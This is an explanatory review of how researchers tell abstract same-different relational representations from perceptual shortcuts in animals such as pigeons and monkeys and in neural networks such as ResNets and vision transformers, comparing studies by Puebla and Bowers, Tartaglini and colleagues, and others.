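# Telling abstract relational representations from perceptual shortcuts in neural networks

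## What is an abstract relation, and how can a system answer correctly without one?

An abstract relation, such as "same", "different", "larger than" or "above", is a property that two or more items have together, whatever they look like. Psychologists have studied how animals and children learn such relations for about a century. More recently, computer scientists have studied the same question in artificial neural networks, programs that learn a task by adjusting internal numbers until their outputs fit a set of examples. The difficulty in both fields is that a subject can correctly answer "are these two the same?" without representing the relation, because something else in the display, such as a colour, happens to correlate with the right answer. Such a cue is called a perceptual shortcut.

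Redness and roundness are features, which an observer can check on a single item. Membership in a broad category can also be judged this way. *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts* describes how pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether each one contains a person. Judging sameness requires two items. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a function that takes two inputs and returns "true" if they are identical in some respect and "false" otherwise.

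The same idea applies to longer patterns. *Matching Object or Relation?* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) defines the relation in a row of three objects as its colour pattern together with its size pattern, each written in letters. Small-large-small and large-small-large are both ABA, because the letters show only which positions match.

Two things can be the same in one respect and different in another. Two photographs of different parrots, for example, can show the same species but are different pictures. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, counted two objects as the same only if they matched pixel for pixel, and acknowledged that other definitions were possible. An experimenter has to choose a definition before the test, because otherwise nobody can tell which answers are wrong.

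### Three tasks and Premack's ranking

In a match-to-sample task, the subject sees a sample and picks the option identical to it. If the sample is a cup and the options are a cup and a key, the cup is correct. In a same-different task, the subject sees two items and reports whether they match. The correct answer is "same" for two cups and "different" for a cup and a key. In a relational match-to-sample task, the sample is a pair of items, and so is each option. If the sample shows two cups, the correct option might show two keys and the wrong one a shoe and a hat. No item in either option appears in the sample, so only the relation can guide the choice. Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011), in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, call a relation between items first-order and a relation between relations second-order.

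Some versions of relational matching include a wrong option that looks similar to the samples. Minegishi and colleagues build this option entirely from objects that appear in the samples, but arrange them so that the pattern breaks. A subject that goes by surface similarity will choose this option, which is called an object match.

In *The codes of man and beasts* (1983), the psychologist David Premack explained why some of these tasks are harder than others. He distinguished an imaginal code, which works with something like pictures, from a more abstract code that an animal needs to judge relations between relations. Match-to-sample is the least demanding task because an animal can pick whichever option looks most like the sample, or whichever it has just seen. Puebla and Bowers (2024), in *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks*, note that a general sense of similarity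 is enough for this task. The same-different task is more demanding because the subject has to classify the pair by pressing buttons that resemble neither item.

Relational matching is the hardest of the three. Premack explained why in a later essay, *Sameness Versus Difference From Physical Similarity to Analogy*. An animal can tell that two cups are alike by mentally laying one on top of the other. This doesn't work for matching a pair of cups to a pair of keys, because the cups and keys don't coincide. It also fails for matching two pairs that each contain different objects. The animal can instead label each pair "same" or "different" and match the labels, which is how chimpanzees that had learned tokens for the two words succeeded.

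Premack concluded from this that an animal that presses left for two like objects and right for two unlike ones, even with new objects, has shown only a response to physical similarity. He thought the proper test was to compare pairs with pairs. Tartaglini and colleagues instead treat success on same-different pairs of a visually unfamiliar kind as strong evidence of an abstract relation. Pepperberg (1987) had already described a significant debate about what the animal studies of same and different had demonstrated.

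The ranking also depends on a distinction between features and relations that is less clear than it looks. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, replying to Premack in *Intellectual Codes* (1983), imagined an animal that sees a white disc with red dots and must choose among a plain blue disc, a plain green disc and a yellow disc with purple dots. He guessed that a chimpanzee without language training would pick the dotted one. But "dotted" can also be described as a relation, since some parts of a dotted surface differ from others. Bennett argued that whether a given animal perceives the dots as one simple feature or as a difference between parts is an empirical question. He had no data on the discs, but his point also applies to displays of many icons, where icons that are all the same may simply look smooth.

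### Clever Hans

The standard warning about shortcuts is the case of Hans, a horse in Berlin who in 1904 was tapping out answers to sums and reading number cards for his owner, Mr von Osten, and for some strangers. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, showed him cards that the questioner sometimes knew and sometimes did not. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. Tests with large blinders showed that he needed to see the questioner, since 89% of his answers were right when he could and 6% when he could not. Questioners unwittingly jerked their heads slightly upward once the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping in response.

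An earlier pair of blinders had been too small. In 39 of 108 trials, no one could tell whether Hans had seen around them, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Counting these as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would suggest that the horse needed no visual signal, but a control can't show that unless it reliably removes the signal.

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of machine learning, defines a shortcut as a model's use of a spurious correlation to make a decision. In a task, the model is meant to predict a target, here the word "same" or "different", from certain relevant features of the input. Any correlation between the target and some other feature is spurious, even if it is perfect. Which features count as relevant depends on what the experimenter meant the task to be.

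### Four systems that all answer "same"

Suppose an experimenter trains four systems on pictures of two coloured shapes side by side. Each shape is a red triangle, a blue square or a yellow circle, and nine pictures cover every left-right combination. All the shapes are upright, placed at the same height and about the same size. "Same" means the same shape and colour, at any tilt.

System A has stored the nine pictures with their answers and looks each one up. System B lays the left half of the picture over the right half and answers "same" if all the pixels coincide. System C compares only the two colours. System D compares shape and colour and disregards tilt, so it computes the relation as the experimenter defined it. Shown two red triangles, all four answer "same". They also agree on the other eight pictures, so no score on the training set can tell them apart. New trials can:

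| Trial | A: memorised pair | B: pixel overlap | C: matching colour | D: the relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two red triangles, as in training | same | same | same | same |
| Two green stars | guesses | same | same | same |
| Two red triangles, one tilted | guesses | different | same | same |
| A red triangle and a red square | guesses | different | same | different |

System A has no stored answer for the green stars. It may still be right by luck on one such trial, so the experimenter needs many new pairs, on which A will score about half. Of the other three systems, only B answers "different" for the tilted triangle and only C answers "same" for the red triangle beside the red square, so these two tests distinguish B, C and D from one another.

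No single trial can distinguish system D from all the others. Whenever D answers "same", the colours match, so C also answers "same". Whenever D answers "different", the pixels cannot all coincide, so B also answers "different". An experimenter therefore identifies D by ruling out the other systems. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, comparative cognition in general works this way, and support for a hypothesis grows with the number and plausibility of the alternatives that researchers have eliminated. This method can miss an alternative nobody thought of. For example, a fifth system that compared colour and area would pass every trial in the table as long as the red triangle and the red square differed in area.

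Systems B and C do compare two items, and C would work on colours that were not in its training data. Each computes a kind of sameness in Geiger and colleagues' sense. They count as shortcuts because the experimenter asked about something else, and because every shape in the training pictures had its own colour, so colour always predicted the correct answer.

Animals can behave like system A. In a match-to-sample task with two stimuli, a pigeon sees the sample in the middle and an option on either side. The only possible arrangements are AAB, BBA, ABB and BAA. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes how a bird could score perfectly without any notion of matching by learning to peck left for AAB and BBA and right for ABB and BAA.

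### The networks and how researchers test them

A convolutional network combines nearby pixels first and compares distant parts of a picture only in its later layers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and can compare any patch with any other from its first layers. A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so an experimenter can pose the task in words. Minegishi and colleagues, for instance, label two sample pictures with a nonsense word and ask which of two other pictures the word also describes.

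Pretraining is a network's first, broad training on a large dataset. Two common choices are ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and CLIP, a method that trained networks to match 400 million images with their captions. Fine-tuning is further training of that network on a specific task, such as the 6,400 same-different pictures that Tartaglini and colleagues used for each kind of object. A network that learns from scratch starts from random weights, without pretraining.

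One of these networks came close to being system C. Tartaglini and colleagues trained a vision transformer from scratch on pairs of coloured, textured shapes that were either identical or different in colour, texture and shape, and it classified 91% of such pairs correctly. When they then tested it on pairs that shared only a colour, it called 86% of them "same". It did so for 15% of pairs that shared only a shape, no more than for pairs with nothing in common.

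In-distribution tests use new stimuli of the same visual kind as the training stimuli, and out-of-distribution tests use stimuli of a different kind. Puebla and Bowers trained their networks on outline shapes and tested them on more outlines of that kind and on 13 other sets, including one with the shapes filled in with black. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use a toy example to show why the difference matters. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with stars always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network could have told them apart by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. All three rules also work on new pictures with the same layout, so testing on those can't show which rule the network learned. When the stars and moons changed corners,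 the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned location.

An out-of-distribution test rules out only the cues it disrupts. System B would pass a test on any new kind of object, from handwritten letters to photographs of furniture, as long as the "same" pairs were exact copies in aligned positions. Tartaglini and colleagues raised a version of this worry about their own stimuli, noting that a network might compare small patches of pixels, or even single pixels, instead of whole objects.

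### Three families of design

Transfer tests are designed to rule out memorisation of individual items by training the subject on one set of stimuli and testing it on another. Geiger and colleagues insist that the two sets have no items in common, but how different the sets must be is a matter of judgement. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of pigeon research, reports some transfer from red and green to blue and yellow, but notes that the birds may have treated the new colours as versions of the old ones. It describes training on shapes and then testing on colours as more convincing.

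Stimulus control means removing a surface cue, such as overlap or colour, or making it conflict with the relation, as with the red triangle and red square. Geirhos and colleagues recount an anecdote about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, even though rats have poor colour vision. The rats were actually smelling the paint, and their apparent ability to tell the colours apart disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

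Experimenters can vary how many different items the subject sees, in training or within one display. A large training set is meant to make item-by-item learning impractical. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* describes pigeons that learned a same-different task with a large number of colour photographs and then did well with new ones. Because repetition encourages item-specific learning, Truppa and colleagues required significance at the 1% level when monkeys worked with a few recurring stimuli, and at the 5% level when no stimulus recurred within a session. Varying the display, for example by cutting an array of sixteen icons down to two, addresses a different shortcut. The subject may be responding to display entropy, a measure in bits of how varied the items in one display are, without comparing any two of them.

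## What does success on unfamiliar stimuli show?

A transfer test measures how much of its accuracy a trained subject keeps on items it has never seen. Truppa and colleagues call learning item-specific if it works only for familiar stimuli and relational if it extends to new ones, but some shortcuts also extend to new items.

### First trials and baselines

If correct choices still earn food during the test, an animal can memorise the new items, and after enough trials a high score is no longer evidence of what it learned in the original training. The cleanest evidence comes from the first trial with each of many new items. Experimenters can also withhold the reward on test trials, so the animal has no feedback to learn from.

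Truppa and colleagues gave capuchin monkeys a relational match-to-sample task with only four stimuli, each made of two icons. Three of the five monkeys learned it, after 11,639 trials on average. The experimenters then used four new stimuli in half the trials of each session and familiar stimuli in the other half. They counted transfer as immediate if a monkey got at least 80% of the new trials right within two sessions, or 192 trials in all. No monkey managed this, although two of them were tested on six different sets. But the monkeys eventually learned each new set they completed, and on average they learned the second set in 65% fewer trials than the first.

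That speed-up might reflect a partial grasp of the relation, or just practice at this kind of task. Zentall (2021), in *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, describes monkeys that worked through a long series of problems, each with a new pair of objects, only one of which earned a reward. Their accuracy on the second trial of a problem rose from about 65% early in the series to about 98% after some 60 problems. They seem to have learned to choose an object again if it had just earned a reward and to switch if it had not. This strategy works on any new pair and doesn't require judging whether the two objects are the same.

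Trials with familiar items in the same sessions provide a baseline. Transfer is full if the subject is as accurate with new items as with familiar ones, and partial if its accuracy falls between chance and the baseline. Partial transfer can have different causes. A subject that scores 75% on a two-choice test may be applying the relation to every item but making frequent mistakes, or it may be responding perfectly to the half of the items that resemble its training items and guessing on the rest. The experimenter needs scores for individual items to distinguish these cases.

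Baseline trials can also show that only part of an animal's behavior extends to new items. *Temporal dynamics of task switching and abstract-concept learning in pigeons* describes birds that had to pick the matching option in the first half of each session and the non-matching option in the second half. With familiar stimuli, all the birds shifted from matching towards non-matching as the session went on. With new stimuli, one group applied the matching rule in both halves, and the other group applied the non-matching rule in both. Each group could use one rule on new items but had apparently tied the other rule to the training items.

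Some matching studies have no transfer stage. Gjinaj, Dadda and Miletto Petrazzini (2025), in *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure*, explain that a judgement of sameness has to extend to novel stimuli, but their procedure ended with training. Their guppies succeeded with two colours, two shapes and a set of twelve shapes. Each of the twelve shapes was the sample once a day for 20 days, so a fish could have learned a separate response to each one.

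### New items that resemble the old ones

Even perfect performance on first trials can result from stimulus generalisation alone, the tendency of animals to respond to a new stimulus as they respond to familiar ones that look like it. Zentall raises this worry about the pigeons that learned to match red and green and then did fairly well with blue and yellow. Suppose a bird has learned two separate habits, "red in the middle, peck red" and "green in the middle, peck green", and that yellow looks more like red to it and blue more like green. A yellow sample then triggers the first habit, so the bird pecks the redder of the two options, which is yellow, and matches correctly without using any rule about matching.

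Training on shapes and testing on colours removes this explanation, because yellow is no more like a circle than blue is. Gjinaj and colleagues describe honeybees that passed a similar test in both directions. Bees that had learned to match blue and yellow went on to match vertical and horizontal gratings, and bees trained on the gratings went on to match the colours. Resemblance between the old and new stimuli can hardly explain this, so the bees must have compared the options with the sample in some way, although a general sense of similarity would be enough for this task.

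The outcome also depends on which new items the experimenter pairs. According to *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, monkeys and pigeons both transferred to a new pair of a colour and a shape, and both failed with a pair of new shapes. The pigeons matched the monkeys only after training with three stimuli instead of two and having to peck the sample 20 times before choosing. A colour and a shape are presumably easier to tell apart than two shapes. If so, the animals may have failed because they had trouble telling the new shapes apart, and an experimenter who had used only one of the pairs would have drawn the wrong general conclusion.

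Zentall also describes a test that uses only familiar colours, which is useful because pigeons tend to be wary of novelty. With four colours as samples, one group of birds learned to pick the option that matched the sample and another learned to pick the option that did not. During training each sample appeared with only one non-matching colour. On test trials the experimenters replaced one of the two options with a colour that the birds had never seen with that sample. In the non-matching group, replacing the correct option barely affected accuracy, but replacing the matching option lowered it sharply. These birds had apparently been finding the matching colour and avoiding it, instead of memorising which colour to peck. This is good evidence that the match mattered to them, but not that they had learned a general rule, since four separate habits of the form "when the sample is red, avoid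 red" would produce the same result.

### Puebla and Bowers's test for networks

Researchers can freeze a network's weights before testing it, which removes one difficulty of the animal test. The network learns nothing from the test pictures, so every picture counts as a first trial. But new shapes can still resemble the training shapes, since a program that draws random outlines can produce any number of new shapes that are all of the same kind as those in training.

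In 2020, Christina Funke and Judy Borowski of the University of Tübingen showed that a 50-layer convolutional network could exceed 90% accuracy on a same-different problem, according to the science magazine Nautilus. The problem came from the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, a collection of 23 puzzles built from random outline shapes. This early success was limited because they did not test the network on pictures from outside that collection.

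In *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, Puebla and Bowers (2022) trained networks on the same problem and then tested them on nine other sets they designed. In every set, "same" meant identical apart from position. Some sets, such as irregular polygons drawn in thin black lines, looked much like the training pictures. Others had thicker lines, random line colours or shapes filled with black, and one consisted of arrows.

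They scored the networks by AUC, which is the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen "same" picture a higher "same" score than a randomly chosen "different" picture. AUC is 0.5 at chance and 1 when the ranking is perfect. Unlike accuracy, it doesn't depend on where the network's cutoff between the two answers lies, so a network that ranks new pictures correctly can get a high AUC even if its cutoff is in the wrong place.

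ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer convolutional network, scored above 0.9 on new pictures of the kind it was trained on and above 0.8 on the three sets that looked most like them. It scored 0.7 or less on the coloured, filled, line and arrow sets. Networks with 18 to 152 layers showed the same overall pattern.

Puebla and Bowers also tested whether the networks had failed because they could not make out the new shapes. They trained the networks to report whether the lower object was to the left or right of the upper one, using pictures from all ten sets, while still teaching them same-different only on the original outlines. The networks judged position almost perfectly on every set, but ResNet-50 still did poorly at same-different on lines and arrows. In another simulation, the networks were trained on both tasks with all ten sets, then tested on four new ones: rectangles, straight lines, pairs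 of connected squares and pairs of connected circles. They again judged position almost perfectly, but their same-different scores were middling on the rectangles and poor on the other three sets. Most of the errors were "different" pairs that the networks classified as "same".

So the networks could locate the objects, but they may not have been able to detect the relevant differences between them. Judging position requires no detail of shape, and the two rectangles in a "different" pair might differ by only four pixels in height. Feeding the two objects into separate channels, so that the network no longer had to locate them, improved some scores, but others remained poor.

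The 2024 study by Puebla and Bowers extended this protocol to match-to-sample and to networks with more specialised designs. Most were object-centric, meaning they have some mechanism for separating objects from the background and from each other. Each network trained on 28,000 pictures of outline shapes until it reached 99% accuracy on separate pictures of the same kind or ran out of training time. The test used 11,200 new pictures of that kind and 11,200 from each of the 13 other sets. The table gives the average accuracy over the 13 unfamiliar sets, where guessing would score 50%.

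| Network | Design | Match-to-sample | Same-different |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard convolutional network | 65.1% | 68.9% |
| GAMR | Moves its attention around the picture and stores what it finds | 81.2% | 79.8% |
| OCRA | Takes a series of glimpses | 86.4% | 75.9% |
| OCRAbs | Computes relations between pairs of separated objects | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| CLIP-ViT | Vision transformer with CLIP pretraining | 72.2% | 72.7% |
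| RViT | Runs a vision transformer repeatedly | 81.7% | 67.5% |
| SA-RN | Separates objects into "slots" and compares them in pairs | 81.7% | 67.2% |

ResNet-50 scored 99.2% at match-to-sample and 99.0% at same-different on new pictures of the kind used in training, so testing on those alone would have suggested that it had mastered both tasks. All six specialised networks beat it on unfamiliar pictures at match-to-sample, but only four did at same-different, which fits Premack's ranking of the tasks.

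The averages hide large differences between sets. In each task, ResNet-50 exceeded 90% on two of the 13 sets, the irregular polygons and the open polygons. GAMR, the best network at same-different, did worst on filled shapes, while CLIP-ViT did well on them. If a network had learned the relation and made only occasional errors, those errors should be spread more evenly across the sets. Puebla and Bowers concluded that the objects' features were driving the results, which is hard to dispute given these scores.

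High transfer scores would not have shown that a network represents the relation abstractly either. Puebla and Bowers also examined the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, or ESBN, which receives the two objects as separate images. When each object was centred in its image, the network learned the task quickly and transferred perfectly to every unfamiliar set, but it could not learn the task when the objects were in random positions. Puebla and Bowers then tested the trained network on pairs of identical random-noise images. When they inverted one pixel in one image of a pair, the network's probability for "same" fell from almost 1 to almost 0. The network was checking whether two whole images were identical, much like system B in the earlier example.

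### A network that did transfer

Tartaglini and colleagues obtained a much better result with a CLIP-pretrained vision transformer. They fine-tuned it on pairs of random outline shapes, drawn from a training set of 1,200 shapes, and tested it on kinds of object absent from fine-tuning. It scored 97.7% on handwritten characters, 99.1% on coloured and textured shapes and 96.7% on photographs of objects. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, fine-tuned on the same kind of outlines, scored between 57% and 63% on those three sets. The CLIP transformer's success also depended heavily on the fine-tuning images, as its accuracy on outlines fell to chance when it was fine-tuned on photographs.

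These figures are medians of five runs, and one of the five with outlines did substantially worse on all three unfamiliar sets. The runs started from identical pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training pictures. So this training can produce a network that transfers almost perfectly, but doesn't always.

Tartaglini and colleagues worried that a network might compare only small patches of pixels, so they rendered 1,024 realistic scenes of two objects on a table, using 16 three-dimensional models such as a mug and a rubber duck. They rotated each object independently, varied the camera angle and allowed one object to partly hide the other, so the two objects in a scene never matched pixel for pixel. The CLIP-pretrained transformers scored 80–90% on these scenes without further training, and the ResNets failed to transfer consistently.

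This rules out exact pixel matching as an explanation for the transformers' performance. It is weaker evidence that they compared whole shapes, because the 16 models also differed in colour and texture, and a network could partly succeed by comparing those.

### Why the two groups disagree

In 2024, Puebla and Bowers tested a CLIP-pretrained transformer of the same type and size, also trained on outline shapes. It failed to reach high accuracy on seven of their 13 sets, and they wrote that this cast "serious doubts" on the claim of a generalisable sameness relation. They also noted that Tartaglini and colleagues had used only nine of the 13 sets and that the other four were among the hardest. The two studies differ in several respects.

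| | Puebla and Bowers, 2024 | Tartaglini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 28,000, with thin outlines | 6,400, with outlines three pixels thick |
| Meaning of "same" | An exact copy in another position | An exact copy in another position |
| Unfamiliar stimuli | 13 sets of simple drawn shapes | Characters, coloured shapes, photographs, 3D scenes |
| "Different" pairs | Often close variants of one shape | Two separate objects |
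| Reported score | Mean of ten runs | Median of five runs |

The row on "different" pairs probably matters most. Tartaglini and colleagues' "different" pairs included, for example, photographs of two separate objects. In Puebla and Bowers's set of lines, a "different" pair is a zigzag and its mirror image. In the straight-line set, both lines have the same tilt but one is longer. These sets look unfamiliar, but they also require a finer judgement than anything in training.

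In a later version of their paper, Tartaglini and colleagues tested their best network on all 13 sets, and the results confirmed most of the problems. The network was nearly perfect on seven sets and failed on the lines and arrows. On the four sets they had previously left out, it classified at least 99.9% of the pictures as "same". They proposed two reasons.

The network may compute a "fuzzy" sameness. It would measure how similar its internal representations of the two objects are and answer "same" above some threshold, set during training on random outlines that differ a great deal. To test this, Tartaglini and colleagues gave the network pictures of single objects and measured the average similarity of its representations within each set. The network did badly on the five sets whose objects were most alike by this measure. It also failed on arrows, although they were not especially similar.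 Tartaglini and colleagues suggested that it may have had trouble separating the arrows or working out which way they pointed.

The other proposed reason is that the network ignores reflection. In new test sets built to check this, every "different" pair consisted of an object and its mirror image. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 77.1% on outlines, from 97.7% to 51.6% on characters and from 96.7% to 51.8% on photographs, because the network classified most of the mirrored pairs as "same". This tolerance may come from pretraining, which often includes flipped copies of images.

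The mirror-image evidence is the more convincing of the two because the experimenters changed one thing and the predicted errors appeared. A badly placed threshold explains less. If it were the whole problem, the network would still rank "same" pictures above "different" ones, and its AUC would stay high. This was partly true for connected circles, where the AUC was well above chance, but the AUC was only slightly above chance for rectangles and straight lines and exactly at chance for connected squares. On those sets the network had lost most of the information it needed, so moving the threshold would not recover it.

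Whether this counts as failing to learn "same" depends on the definition, and the result is due to the training pictures as much as to the network. Two random outlines are hardly ever mirror images or slightly resized copies of each other, so a network that treats such pairs as "same" will still get practically every training picture right. Nothing in its training shows that the experimenters meant position to be the only permitted difference. This tolerance also helps the network with the 3D scenes, where a mug seen from two angles has to count as one kind of object.

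Puebla and Bowers's results justify the conclusion that this network hasn't learned exact sameness for arbitrary shapes, but they don't show that its judgements are confined to shapes like those in training. The results with photographs and 3D scenes are strong evidence against such a limit. Tartaglini and colleagues have found a comparison that works for very different kinds of object when the differences to be detected are large. They go too far in calling it a general concept of equality, because the network can't tell a zigzag from its reflection.

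### Changing how the network learns

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025) tested much smaller convolutional networks, with two, four or six layers and no pretraining, on Puebla and Bowers's original problem and nine sets. After ordinary training on all ten kinds of picture, the networks mostly stayed at chance, even on new pictures of those kinds. Gupta and colleagues then used the same pictures for meta-learning, which trains a network to learn from some examples in a way that helps with others.

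Each episode contains pictures of one kind of shape, split into a support set of four to ten labelled pictures, on which the network practises, and a query set of three, on which it is then tested. Ordinary training adjusts the weights φ to minimise the sum of the errors L(φ) over all kinds of picture. Meta-learning instead adjusts the starting weights θ to minimise the sum of the errors after a practice step, L(φ′), where φ′ = θ − α∇L(θ) and α is the step size. A cue that helps only with the support pictures is of little use on the query set, which should push the network towards something more general.

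To test transfer, Gupta and colleagues left one kind of shape out of training and tested the six-layer network on it, repeating this for each kind. The network scored about 95% or more on every kind except arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. In those three, a "different" pair consists of the same parts rearranged, or of a shape and its mirror image, so the difficulty with close variants seems to persist under a very different training method. Gupta and colleagues did not include the rectangles, straight lines, connected squares or connected circles.

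The test is also a little easier than a first-trial test. If the test episodes are structured like the training episodes, as the method description suggests, the network trains on a few labelled pictures of the unfamiliar kind before being tested. This is like giving an animal several rewarded trials with the new items first. The scores are still far above those from ordinary training on the same pictures, but they measure how well the network adapts to a new kind of shape after a few examples. A fixed rule for "same" might score higher or lower.

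## Does training on more varied examples produce a more abstract rule?

No training example taught Tartaglini and colleagues' best network to call mirror images "different". More varied examples should leave fewer shortcuts available. Researchers of animal cognition tested this idea by increasing training variety, meaning the number of different items, or kinds of item, that a subject encounters in training.

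### Set-size expansion

In the early experiments, a large training set was not enough to produce an abstract rule. *Avian Visual Cognition* describes a 1983 experiment in which pigeons practised a same-different task for nearly 20,000 trials with 210 pictures. They averaged over 80% correct with those pictures but only 62% with new ones.

Jeffrey Katz and Anthony Wright later varied the number of training pictures. In their method, set-size expansion, the experimenter trains a subject on a few items, tests transfer, enlarges the training set and tests again. *Same/Different Reversal Learning in Pigeons (Columba livia)* (Goodman, 2011) describes the procedure they used with pigeons. A bird pecked a picture 20 times, and then a second picture and a white rectangle appeared. Pecking the second picture meant "same" and pecking the rectangle meant "different". Training began with eight pictures,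 which make 8 "same" pairs and 56 "different" pairs.

Once a bird had learned these, it completed six test sessions, each with 90 familiar trials and 10 trials made from new pictures. No new picture appeared on more than one trial. The experimenters then repeatedly doubled the training set, up to 1,024 pictures, and tested transfer after every doubling except the one to 16.

After training with eight pictures, pigeons and monkeys scored 50% on new ones, which is chance. As the training set grew, their scores on new pictures rose to the 80–85% they achieved with familiar ones (Wright and Kelly, 2017, *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*). Goodman reports no transfer in the pigeons at 32 pictures and partial transfer at 64 and 128. Two members of the crow family did better than the pigeons, and *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept*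 gives the result for one of them, magpies.

| Species | New pictures, after training with 8 | Training set needed for full transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Pigeons | 50% | 256 pictures |
| Rhesus and capuchin monkeys | 50% | 128 pictures |
| Clark's nutcrackers | 66% | 128 pictures |
| Black-billed magpies | above chance | 128 pictures |

In *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016), each doubling of the training set raised the birds' transfer scores by about the same amount. Enlarging the training set also works for match-to-sample. In *Temporal dynamics of task switching and abstract-concept learning in pigeons*, the birds' transfer rose from chance to over 80% as their training set grew from 3 to 768 pictures.

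### Why a larger set favours the relation

With n pictures there are n² pairs, counting which picture is on top, so a bird that memorised every pair would have four times as many to store each time the set doubled. Eight pictures make 64 pairs, and 1,024 pictures make more than a million. The bird would also get less practice with each pair as the set grew. At 50 "different" trials a session, each "different" pair made from eight pictures comes up about once a session, while seeing every "different" pair made from 1,024 pictures would take about 21,000 sessions. A rule that compares the two pictures is no harder to store for a large set than for a small one.

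The animals' learning speed fits this account. Wright and Kelly report that pigeons and monkeys took 3,000–4,000 trials to learn the first eight pictures and fewer to learn each larger set. A memoriser could store 1,024 entries instead of a million by keeping only the "same" displays and answering "different" to everything else. It would then score 50% on the transfer test, because it would call every new pair "different".

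Practice alone does not explain the improvement. Control pigeons that trained for just as long on only the original eight pictures never transferred to new pictures. Stimulus generalisation is harder to exclude, because the more pictures a bird knows, the more likely it is that a new one resembles one of them. Katz, Sturz and Wright (2010), in *Domain is a Moving Target for Relational Learning*, reply that transfer rose much faster than generalisation would predict. People's ratings of how similar the new pictures were to the old ones also had little or no correlation with the animals' scores, but this is evidence against generalisation only if pigeons and people see similarity in roughly the same way.

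Katz and colleagues also doubt that the animals began by memorising pairs, because a switch from memory to a relational rule should produce a sudden jump in transfer, and they saw a steady rise. In other experiments, pigeons learned half the pairs that could be made from three pictures and then succeeded with the other half. They also succeeded with upside-down and swirled versions of the pictures, but not with new pictures. Katz and colleagues call this restricted-domain relational learning, in which the bird compares the two pictures from the start, but the comparison works only for pictures that share the characteristics of the training set. As the training set grows, the comparison works for a wider range of pictures.

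The domain can also shrink when training becomes less varied. Katz and colleagues retrained six pigeons that had reached full transfer with 1,024 pictures, using only the original eight. Accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points to 93.6% with the familiar pictures but fell by 9.2 points to 75.8% with new ones, and it stayed there over four rounds of training and testing. They consider interference between trials as one possible explanation. With only eight pictures, the lower picture has often appeared a trial or two earlier, and habits that help a bird disregard that earlier appearance may not suit new pictures.

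Pigeons that started with 32 pictures transferred better than pigeons that trained on 8 and then 16 before reaching 32, so gradually enlarging the training set does not seem to be what makes the method work. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* suggests that a similar carryover from small sets delayed the pigeons in the original experiment, and that all the species may need only 64–128 pictures under better conditions.

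Some procedures need far less variety. Training with three pictures was enough for pigeons to transfer match-to-sample when they had to peck the sample 20 times before choosing, but the same 20 pecks did not produce transfer in the same-different task with eight pictures. Wright and Kelly describe newly hatched ducklings that needed even fewer examples. The ducklings spent 25 minutes with one moving pair of objects, either identical or different, and then preferred to follow whichever of two new pairs had the same relation. The number of examples an animal needs therefore depends on the task and on what the procedure makes it attend to, and 256 pictures is not a general threshold for pigeons.

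### Harlow's learning sets

In 1949, the psychologist Harry Harlow gave monkeys a series of different two-object problems, like those Zentall describes, instead of adding more items to one problem. The monkeys got better at solving new problems. Harlow called this "learning to learn" and the resulting ability a learning set (Falcone, Bevacqua and colleagues, 2013, *Transfer of the Nonmatch-to-Goal rule in Monkeys across Cognitive Domains*).

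In a problem of this kind, the choice of which object earns food is arbitrary, so remembering objects from earlier problems doesn't help with the next one. A monkey can carry over only a strategy for using the first trial's outcome, such as staying with a rewarded object and otherwise switching. That strategy doesn't require judging whether objects are the same. Training on varied examples can eliminate rules tied to particular items without determining which of the remaining rules a subject will learn.

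Falcone and colleagues found that a rule can transfer widely after training with few items. Two monkeys learned to choose whichever of two objects they had not chosen on the previous trial, practising for about nine months with three sets of four objects. The experimenters then changed the task so that the monkeys had to avoid the location they had just chosen, and both transferred the rule within the first session. This is weaker evidence than success on the first trials would be, because sessions typically included hundreds of rewarded trials. But the objects' shapes and colours were irrelevant in the new task, so resemblance between old and new stimuli can't explain the result.

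### Variety of position in early networks

Variety seemed to have the opposite effect on convolutional networks trained from scratch. In *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018) made pictures from small square patterns of black and white pixels. They could vary the width of the patterns, the width of the whole picture and the number of patterns in it. They used the same pictures for two tasks, one in which the network judged whether the patterns were arranged horizontally or vertically, and one in which it judged whether at least two were identical.

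They trained a four-layer network ten times at each setting, on 20 million pictures each time, and averaged its accuracy over the whole of training. The network learned to judge arrangement almost immediately at every setting. In the same-different task, wider pictures and more patterns lowered the average accuracy from around 0.95 to 0.8 in the runs that learned at all. With pictures more than 60 pixels wide, over half the runs never rose above chance. Networks with more layers or more filters showed the same trend.

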